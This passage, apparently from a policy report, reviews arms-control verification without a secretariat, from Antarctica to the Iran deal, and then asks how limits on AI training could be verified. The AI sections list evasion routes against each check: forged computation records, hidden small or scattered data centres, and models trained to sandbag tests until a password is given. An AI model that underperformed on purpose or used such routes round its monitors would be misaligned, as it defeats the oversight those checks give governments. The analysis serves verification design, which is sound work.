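With a condition of 90 percent, the treaty would bind nobody until both leading states had ratified it. Middle powers could sign at little risk, and neither leading state would have to commit before the other. The treaty might then remain out of force for decades, as the nuclear test ban has. The test ban has still given governments a standard to cite. North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, although the main nuclear powers had stopped testing for their own reasons before the test ban opened for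 signature or soon afterwards.

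## How have states checked one another without international inspectors?

States without a common inspectorate have sent their own officials, watched from outside, or borrowed an agency that already had inspectors.

### Sending one's own inspectors

Twelve governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and its parties managed without a secretariat until 2004. Under Article VII, each state with a seat at the treaty's decision-making meetings may appoint observers from among its own nationals, and only has to tell the others their names. The observers may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time and inspect any station, or any ship or aircraft loading or unloading there. Each party must also announce its expeditions and stations in advance.

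The Antarctic Treaty sets no limit on the number of inspections and closes no area to them. Governments inspect sparingly, partly because travel there is expensive. Australian teams have inspected 12 times since 1963, or about once every five years, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. Neither superpower would have accepted such terms at home in 1959. They could accept them in Antarctica because research stations hold few military secrets. For the same reason, the treaty is a weak test of whether rivals will open places that matter more to them.

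In 1980s Europe, NATO and the Warsaw Pact each feared that the other might disguise an attack as an exercise. The states at the European security conference had agreed in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops, but the rule reached only 250 kilometres into Soviet territory and did not provide for inspections.

The same states met in Stockholm from January 1984 to strengthen it, again without a standing secretariat. They spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt general declarations, as Moscow wanted, or concrete measures. The talks succeeded only after the Soviet Union indicated in late summer 1986 that it would accept inspections on its soil. The agreement, published by the U.S. Department of State as *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, requires more advance notice for larger military exercises.

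| Size of exercise | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Notify all the others 42 days ahead |
| At least 17,000 troops | Also invite up to two observers from each state |
| More than 40,000 troops | List it by 15 November of the year before |
| More than 75,000 troops | Announce it by 15 November two years before |

A state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect an area. It had to give a reason, but a dispute about the reason could not delay the visit. The other state had to reply within 24 hours and admit a team of up to four within 36 hours of the request. The team then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air. Afterwards its government sent a report to all participants. Notices, requests and complaints went through ordinary diplomatic channels, so the scheme needed no central office.

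The short deadlines worked because an army can't hide 13,000 troops and their vehicles from inspectors in a day and a half. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, of a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

Several rules protected the state under inspection. It could keep inspectors out of military installations, vehicles and ships, though it had to keep these closed areas small. It could also refuse more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. NATO's sixteen members could therefore make only three inspections a year between them in the European part of the Soviet Union, and the text allowed a Soviet ally to use one of those three.

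### Watching from outside

A state may be able to check a limit on large objects that stay outdoors without visiting. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. A navy could slightly exceed a ship's permitted tonnage without anyone noticing, but the Admiralty thought such violations hardly mattered.

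States later used satellites to monitor each other's missiles, as they had used spies and newspapers to monitor battleships. A 1964 proposal to freeze the number of American and Soviet missiles failed, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972 as part of SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which made it possible to count missile silos from orbit. The two governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide missiles from them. Without those promises, either government could have claimed to be within the limit while preventing the other from checking.

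Relying on each state's own surveillance, such as satellites, suits two superpowers better than a group of twenty states. Most of the twenty would have few satellites and would depend on what the others chose to show them. A government that publishes its evidence may also reveal how it collected that evidence, and so lose its chance of catching the next violation.

### Borrowing the nuclear agency's inspectors

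In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement on its nuclear programme with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep only a small stockpile, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The parties relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already had inspectors, and so saved themselves the work of setting up an inspectorate. Last year the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities around the world, according to Yeni Safak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

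The parties to the 2015 Iran nuclear deal kept the political decisions for themselves, in a Joint Commission on which each had one vote. If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to settle the matter. The commission then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three days to comply. Five of the eight votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit even if they voted together. Critics objected that the total of 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a small site.

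Any party to the Iran nuclear deal with a serious complaint could take it to the UN Security Council. The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under this "snapback" rule, Russia and China could not use a veto to protect Iran. The parties also settled these procedures before Iran received its main rewards, whereas the governments in the Six-Party Talks left verification until late.

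The deal began to fail because President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, not because inspectors missed something. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. The withdrawal left the Western members of the commission with only four votes. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped the extra transparency measures it had accepted under the deal. It later argued that the American withdrawal and European failures had entitled it to do so, according to IRNA's *Iran releases note on Grossi’s reports to IAEA Board of Governors*. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent needed for a bomb.

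In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which returned in late September. Russia and China could not veto this, though they and Iran reject it as unlawful. The procedure worked as its drafters intended but did not restore the inspections.

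By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit, the IAEA (2025) reported. Iran still refused to open the bombed ones. In *Iran refuses inspection of nuclear sites until IAEA provides new guidelines*, Tawfeeq (2025) reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA first had to set rules for inspecting sites damaged in a war. A second war began on 28 February 2026. That September inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

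Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as telling the IAEA's board, "We will not accept being bombed" while also having to provide detailed information about nuclear sites. A government whose inspected facilities have been bombed will be slow to describe what is left of them, even though the attackers probably knew where the main sites were without the IAEA's help.

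### A protocol that never reached a vote

After the VEREX experts reported on ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, a new negotiating group, also supported by the UN, met from 1995 to draft a binding protocol. The protocol would have created an international organisation to collect declarations from laboratories and factories, visit some of these sites and investigate suspected violations.

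By spring 2001 the group had a rolling text of 343 pages, full of brackets. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a compromise of 218 pages. When the session opened in July, speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using his text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Two days later the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support it, even with changes. International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001) gives most of his reasons in his own words:

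- The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list changed often. The ban on chemical weapons was easier to check because companies make the main ingredients in a limited number of recognisable plants.
- Inspectors would see only a small and almost random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.
- Even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.
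- Visits could expose trade secrets, such as the layout of a production line, and American research on defending against germ weapons.
- Some delegations wanted the protocol to end separate export controls on biological technology.

Supporters of the protocol thought declarations, visits and investigations together would make a government less confident that it could keep a weapons programme secret, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden laboratory. Mahley replied that the scheme would do little to deter such a government, because it could hide its work in places it did not have to declare. His view rested more on judgment than on evidence, since nobody had tried such inspections on a large scale.

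Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, said it would have "embraced" the text. The talks might have failed even with U.S. support, because some states were holding out for concessions on export controls. After Mahley's speech, the delegations could not even agree on a final report, because they disagreed about whether to blame the United States. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still has no inspection body.

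### Why monitoring can be the obstacle

Mahley complained that the inspections would reveal too little about cheating and too much about everything else. Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains why arms control is rare. They reason that fear of secret cheating can't explain it alone, because a state that wants to prove it is complying can let the other side inspect. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

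In one model of arms control, one state may arm in secret while another watches and can respond by arming too or going to war. A deal works only if monitoring is good enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but doesn't reveal so much that the watching state would do better by using the information than by keeping the deal. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 70 percent chance of catching a violation each month. If the monitored state can safely allow inspections that give an 80 percent chance, a deal is possible. If it can safely allow only 50 percent, no deal will work, even if both sides would gain from one.

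In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would expose any cheating at once, and the other side could respond just as it would have done without a deal. Signing would therefore leave it no worse off militarily, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race until one of them cheated.

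The trade-off between verifying a limit and protecting other secrets is mild when the limited item is large, slow to build and kept away from those secrets. It is worse when the item is small or looks like civilian equipment, because inspectors must visit more places and look more closely. It is also worse in a closed society, where a visit reveals more that outsiders didn't know.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods:

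| Case | What inspections might have exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–2003 | How to find and overthrow Saddam Hussein | He obstructed inspectors, and war followed |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | Britain's low stocks of war material | No limits, although the same powers limited warships |
| American and Soviet medium-range missiles, 1980–87 | The design of missiles that the treaty would still allow | Failure at first, then a treaty with narrower inspections |

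Iraq had suspended its work on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by 1996, but kept blocking inspectors. Many of the disputed visits were to Saddam Hussein's palaces or to the security office that had both hidden the weapons programmes and guarded him personally. He had reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons.

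The missile case shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between inspection and secrecy. Satellites could not track missiles on mobile launchers, so the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The two sides eventually agreed to allow access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

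Coe and Vaynman show that governments worried about exposure in all three periods, often in the officials' own words, but it is harder to show that this worry was decisive. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Saddam planned to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections might have had to continue indefinitely to satisfy Washington. Soviet documents are also scarcer than American ones.

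Other explanations fit some of the same cases. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the details of monitoring matter. Vaynman's later book holds that political change inside a country can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of missile talks, so that case supports the book as well as the earlier article. Biology may also break the model's assumption that enough inspectors could always detect cheating, because if Mahley was right about laboratories, no amount of access would have been enough.

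Coe and Vaynman suggest that states could use a third party that enters sensitive sites but reports only whether a state is complying. A standing secretariat could do this if both sides trusted it. When states inspect each other directly, the inspectors work for the governments that might misuse what they see. A separate inspectorate does not fully remove this risk, since CIA agents infiltrated UN teams in Iraq.

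### How late can detection come?

Monitoring doesn't have to catch a violation at once. A simple repeated game with invented numbers illustrates how long detection can be delayed before a deal breaks down.

Suppose two states have agreed on a limit. Each month, a state gets a payoff of *R* if both comply, *T* if it cheats undetected, and *P* once the agreement has collapsed, where *T* > *R* > *P*. It values next month's payoff at *d* times this month's. If it cheats, the other state finds out after *L* months and the agreement ends for good.

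Complying forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *Pd*ᴸ]/(1 − *d*), because the state gets *T* for *L* months and *P* from then on. Complying is at least as good if

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, the right side is 0.5, and complying is the better choice if detection takes no more than about 13 months. Complying is worth 60 in total, while cheating is worth 58.9 if detection takes 13 months and 61.0 if it takes 14. If *T* rises to 9, the right side becomes 0.75 and detection must take less than 6 months. The table gives the longest allowable detection delay in whole months and shows that patience matters as much as temptation.

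| Monthly discount factor *d* | Longest delay if *T* = 5 | Longest delay if *T* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 months | 28 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 5 months |
| 0.90 | 6 months | 2 months |

A government can have a low *d* without being short-sighted if it expects the agreement to end soon anyway, perhaps because the other country is about to elect a leader who opposes it. The government then has less to lose by cheating.

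In the model, detection is certain and punishment automatic. In practice, *L* has to include the months that governments spend arguing over the evidence and preparing a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think-tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. If nobody responds, the cheating state never drops to *P*, and it gains by cheating however quickly others detect it.

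The model also treats *P* as fixed. If a few months of cheating give a state a lasting lead, it may get more than *R* even after the agreement collapses, and then no realistic speed of detection will deter it. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms also make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that complies may be punished anyway. The model leaves out the drawbacks of monitoring, even though a shorter *L* usually requires more intrusive inspections, which the monitored state may have good reason to refuse.

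When more than two states are involved, somebody also has to decide who will punish a violation, and governments on good terms with the violator may not want to punish it. Yeni Safak reported that Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda when the Security Council met in October 2026 to hear the head of the IAEA on Iran.

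## Could limits on AI be checked in the same way?

Battleships took years to build in full view, and missile silos stay in place, but a trained AI model is a file that anyone with a copy can quickly duplicate. Most proposals for verifying AI limits therefore concentrate on chips, which are physical and hard to make. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to find out whether anyone had used them for a forbidden training run.

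MIRI's *Summary* (2026) reduces verification to checking where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they need. A state can use satellites and spies without another state's permission, but it needs consent to inspect a data centre. Some methods work only if governments set rules for the hardware.

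### Following one training run

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. If the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed, the training takes about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Investigators could look for evidence of the training run in seven places.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it exposes | How to evade it | Available today? |
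|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture and sale | Who received new chips | Customers and chip stocks | Use older, untracked chips, or smuggle new ones | Partly |
| Construction and power use | That a large data centre exists | Little from satellites, more from electricity records | Build small sites or disguise the cooling | Yes, for large sites |
| Records of computation | How a declared run produced a model | Code, data and the model itself, unless a sealed computer does the checking | Forge records or leave a run out | Only in limited experiments |
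| On-site inspection | That the declared chips are there | The site's layout and security | Do the forbidden work elsewhere | Yes |
| Devices on or beside the chips | How much work the chips did, and of what kind | Possibly everything, if someone tampers with the device | Hack the chip or mislead the sensors | Mostly designs |
| Tests of the finished model | What the model can do when tested | The model's weaknesses and the test questions | Submit a different model, or train it to underperform | Yes, with unclear results |
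| Staff reports | That a secret project exists | Trade secrets, and the staff to retaliation | Use a small, closely watched team | Yes, with unknown reliability |

Because AI chips come from so few suppliers, governments could track each new one from the factory to a monitored site, or halt production if tracking failed, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the others are traceable too, but that roughly a million could remain unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as this run needs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified sites housing only 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

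Officials who enforce export controls face a similar task. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and audits of how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer as new. It recommends using export enforcement to try out methods for a later treaty. But China might not trust methods that Washington first developed to restrict China's chip supply.

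A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. The chips could fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower, so an analyst can pick it out in a satellite image. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

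Once a training run starts, the useful evidence is inside the data center. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, a feature meant to run an agreed program on private data and sign the result without revealing the data. It could in principle certify that a particular program produced a particular model. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points to a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in its own and AMD's versions of this and related features. A state hiding a violation would have far more resources than most of the people who find such flaws.

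Devices placed beside the chips avoid some of this difficulty. A network tap copies a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors can record the chips' power use and temperature. States could add these devices to existing data centres and keep the designs simple enough for both sides to examine. A complete network tap would be harder, because engineers would have to redesign some of the equipment that connects the chips.

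When the run ends, testers can examine the model, but they need to know that it is the one the company trained and will use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also lists sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test, as an open problem. A developer could make a model do this until somebody enters a password.

Employees may know about a violation that leaves no physical trace. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see what their company has declared about their own work and meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a meeting doesn't mark anyone as an informer. A government could still confine a secret training run to a few loyal people, and AI agents that write code are reducing how many people such a run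 needs.

### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the American research organisation RAND, group the methods into six layers. In principle, any one layer could be enough to check compliance with the whole agreement.

| Layer | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Need engineering and testing |
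| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Need better ways to infer what the chips are doing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | In use already, with uncertain coverage |

The working paper, which drew on 18 expert interviews, concludes that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that the technical layers will probably remain easy to evade until researchers make substantial progress. It covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, so its conclusion doesn't extend to small clusters.

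Harack and colleagues, in work led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. They think engineers could design and deploy devices beside the chips in as little as several months, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. But they also assume political will, and no government is known to have started an effort on this scale.

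MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys verification methods for three example policy goals. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the same training limits as MIRI's draft treaty. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the host would turn them off and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Verifying that chips are off is much easier than verifying how people use running chips, but turning them off would also stop harmless work.

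*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed new design among that year's papers. A device on every cable between a data centre's computers and the outside world would compute a hash of each message, a short string that would change if anyone altered the message but doesn't reveal its contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they would choose some at random, and the host would have to produce the matching messages inside a sealed facility.

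The device would make it difficult to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. A host could try to hide information in the timing of messages or in their technical headers, so the device rewrites both. It can't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the design also needs guards and cameras. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have published a specification but no test results from a working device.

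Ordinary inspection is the most mature option. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres, factories and chip stores as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the highest level of assurance isn't yet feasible. That level would combine short-notice visits with hardware checks and constant monitoring for deception.

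### A visiting team at a declared data centre

No rival governments are known to have tried the check below. It combines methods from Baker and colleagues and from Harack and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. The operator of a data centre with 10,000 H100s declares that, in the past 90 days, the site spent 26 days on a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 64 answering customers' requests. The declared run is legal. But the site could have done 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the 90 days, so the visiting team also has to check how the chips were used on the other 64.

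The host declares the serial number and position of every chip, the dates of each job and the site's power use. During training, it saved a snapshot of the model every seven and a half minutes, which divides the run into 5,000 segments. At the time, it sent the visitors' government a hash of each snapshot and of the code and data used, so the visitors would notice if it changed any of them now.

The team first takes a random sample of the chips. If a share *p* of the items in a declaration is false and the team checks *k* of them, its chance of finding at least one false item is

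1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the host has removed 1 percent of the chips, checking 300 gives the visitors a 95 percent chance of noticing. They also look for undeclared cables and rooms.

Next the team recomputes randomly chosen segments of the training run. For each segment, they start from a saved snapshot, repeat the declared training and check whether the result matches the next snapshot. They use a separate cluster of 500 H100s because the host's own machines might be rigged to produce the expected result. If the host has falsified 5 percent of the segments, 60 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one and take about six days. If it has falsified only 1 percent, the same chance requires 300 checks, which take a month.

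Random checks are unlikely to find a single forged join. If the host has joined pieces of two different runs, perhaps only one segment in 5,000 is false, and 300 checks have a 6 percent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every segment in ways that need little computation, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's internal numbers. The visitors could also choose the random order of the training data in advance, which would defeat forgeries that depend on a carefully arranged order. Experiments have tested these defences only to a limited extent, and a clever host might invent a new attack.

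For the other 64 days, the team reruns a random sample of customers' requests. The same model should give exactly the same answers if the host has recorded all its random choices and both sides do the arithmetic the same way. The team then uses the power readings to estimate whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. This estimate is rough because chips can draw power without doing much useful computation. An error of 10 percent in the site's total could hide 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well under this treaty's cap but three times the cap MIRI wants.

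The host wants to keep its model, code and customers' data secret, and the visitors want to keep their test questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Both sides could secure the 500-chip cluster together. The visitors would supply and operate the machines, while the host would guard the room and control what leaves it. Ideally, only a "pass" or "fail" would leave. A longer answer would help the visitors understand a failure but would also make it easier for them to smuggle out information.

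A team could already count chips and interview staff, but it would have more trouble with the sealed cluster. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot test with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but all of them wanted the test to succeed. Under a treaty, the host may want to deceive the visitors, and the visitors may want to steal the host's model.

### Who could do the secretariat's jobs?

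One inspection involves several jobs that a permanent staff would normally do. Somebody has to keep the declarations, make sure different teams' tests give comparable results, and rule on inconclusive evidence. States without a secretariat have four obvious candidates for these jobs, each with different risks.

| Candidate | Custody of data | Calibration of tests | Rulings on ambiguous findings |
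|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating national teams | Each handover creates another chance to copy secrets | Results may change with the team | Teams may protect allies or accuse rivals |
| A neutral state's laboratory | Secure storage is possible, but spies have one obvious target | Consistent, if it can hire enough experts | A small state may fear offending a large one |
| National safety institutes | They answer to their own governments | They have the most relevant experience, but China is outside their network | They can explain the evidence but can't commit governments |
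| A borrowed agency, such as the IAEA | It has procedures for secrets, but would need a new mandate | It would have to recruit AI specialists | Its governing board may include states outside the agreement |

National teams have an advantage over the others because large states have intelligence services. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that would hire citizens of third countries to interview staff. This might reassure the inspected state a little, though the office would still answer to one government.

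States may find it easier to adopt the IAEA's methods than to set up a similar agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's verification mechanisms one by one as a guide for AI. Some, such as sealed cameras and checks of a building's design, could probably be used in data centres with little change. But the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, which can't be copied the way an AI model can, so its methods offer little help if someone steals a model.

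No single candidate should have all three jobs. Custody could be the easiest to arrange, because the sensitive files could stay with the company that owns them. The visitors need only the hashes, which a neutral laboratory could also store in case of a dispute. The same laboratory could house the sealed cluster, much like the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Each side would have to inspect the cluster and keep monitoring it, since either could try to tamper with it.

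The safety institutes and a Chinese laboratory could calibrate the tests together. Before each round of inspections, every team would test the same openly available model and compare scores. Teams with very different results would have to find out why before they tested a secret model.

Governments would have to rule on ambiguous findings themselves, because the consequences are political. They could agree beforehand on a sequence of steps, which Baker and colleagues describe in roughly this order:

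1. Ask the host to explain.
2. Investigate the suspicious site or job more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows.
4. Ask the host to turn off the chips concerned.
5. Impose a partial penalty.

Each step needs a deadline, as in the Iran nuclear deal, or a host could keep offering explanations while it finished a forbidden training run. The parties would also have to decide who can move the process to the next step. If that takes a consensus, the suspected state can block it. If the accuser can do it alone, a rival could use false alarms to shut down data centres. A vote that excludes both the accuser and the suspected state would avoid both problems, although an agreement between only the United States and China would have nobody left to vote.

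### Undeclared sites and scattered training

An inspection team can check only the sites it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less computing power. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach some of the caps in current proposals, again assuming H100s running at 40 percent of top speed.

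| Hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 chips | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 chips | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 chips | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

MIRI's plan uses the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. A state could exceed it in a month with 1,000 chips at one site, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A state would need around 100,000 chips to exceed that within a year, and hiding so many would be difficult, though Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could completely rule it out. A stricter cap may be safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to verify.

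A state could also divide 10,000 chips among a hundred containers in different cities and train one model across all of them. Each container would look like ordinary commercial equipment. The containers would have to exchange data, which usually slows training, but developers are getting better at training across separate sites. Tracking chips from the factory would still help, because each container needs a hundred of them. Whistleblowers would also help, because people have to install and maintain the equipment.

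Chip tracking would fail if developers learned to train on ordinary gaming computers. Shops sell gaming chips to the public, and a hundred of the best from the H100's generation had about as much computing power as 33 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such chips out of their analysis. A treaty that covered them would require governments to watch millions of private buyers, which few would want to do.

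More efficient algorithms make all these routes easier. If efficiency triples every year, a run that needs a 10,000-chip site today will fit into a 1,000-chip site in about 25 months. If it grows sixfold a year, that will take about 15 months. Inspectors may therefore have only a year or two before a violation becomes too small for satellites to find. Baker and colleagues accept that verification can't hold back a given ability forever, but they see it as a way to watch the most advanced systems and give people time to build defences before similar systems spread.

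### Models that need no new training run

Checks on training would not detect the theft or publication of a finished model. A thief gets the result of a huge training run without using any of the chips, and governments cannot recall a model once its developer has published it. New owners may also want to train the model further, which can take much less computing power. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could reach the draft's limit for such training in about six months.

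Inspectors would have a better chance of catching someone who ran a stolen model for millions of users or as thousands of agents, because that takes many chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. The operator of a declared data centre running a stolen model would then have to forge that history or leave the work out of the centre's records. The rule wouldn't catch a small group that needed only a few copies, for example to plan a cyberattack. Better security at the companies that hold dangerous models would do more against such groups than any inspection.

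Running a model can also improve it. A company can have its model solve a million problems, then train the next model on the best answers. In a simple log, most of this work looks the same as serving customers. Baker and colleagues warn that a check that only separates training from use will become less informative as developers rely more on model-generated data.

Inspectors could work backwards from the training data. If the host had to show where a random sample came from, it would have to reveal which model wrote the answers and how much computing power that took. This method fails when the model contributes an idea. An AI agent might spend a week designing a better training method and produce two pages of code, and the next model's training data would not show that it had done so. A limit on automated research would therefore depend heavily on employees and on records of what the agents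 were asked to do.

### How much certainty is enough?

Sceptics can point out that a state only has to defeat the weakest check. Perfect inspections of every declared data centre achieve little if the forbidden run takes place in a secret warehouse. The technical methods also haven't been tested against a government trying to defeat them, and researchers with small budgets have often broken similar security features. Even the more hopeful studies leave out much of the politics. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, don't examine legal barriers, sovereignty or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would have to rely mostly on satellites, visits, spies and staff.

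Optimists reply that verification only has to deter cheating, not make it impossible. If each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in a given year, and the layers work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 88 percent. Evading one layer can also expose a violator to another. A state that builds an underwater data centre to avoid satellites has to hire one of the few companies that know how, whose employees may reveal the project.

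That calculation overstates the chance of detecting a hidden site filled with chips that were sold before tracking began. Inspectors would have no taps or sensors there, so detection would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and the combined chance would fall to 66 percent. It would fall further if the same secret police frightened the whistleblowers, coached the people interviewed and kept out the spies. A leader who expected a decisive advantage might accept that risk.

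The optimists have the better case for high caps and narrow rules. To check a ceiling on the number of chips each state owns, inspectors would have to find the chips but not know what they compute. To check that companies run an agreed safety test on each model they declare, inspectors would not have to search for hidden sites. The sceptics are more convincing about a strict cap on training and about almost any limit on research. With the methods available now, a state that accepted either would rely mainly on its own intelligence services to check that others were complying.

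Governments could improve their chances of verifying a limit on AI by starting a shared register of new chips before they agree on the limit. Each unregistered chip sold adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.

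## Which forums have been proposed for AI, and whom would each include?

A shared register of chips would work best if every country with a large data centre took part. But each extra government brings its own interests to the talks and, if decisions require consensus, another veto. A small group can move faster and keep secrets more easily, but it leaves developers more places to work outside its rules. An old result from economics suggests that a forum with both strict rules and many members is hard to sustain.

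### Why strict agreements tend to stay small

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked how many states would stay in an environmental treaty if no world government could force them to. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving on its own and no outsider would gain by joining.

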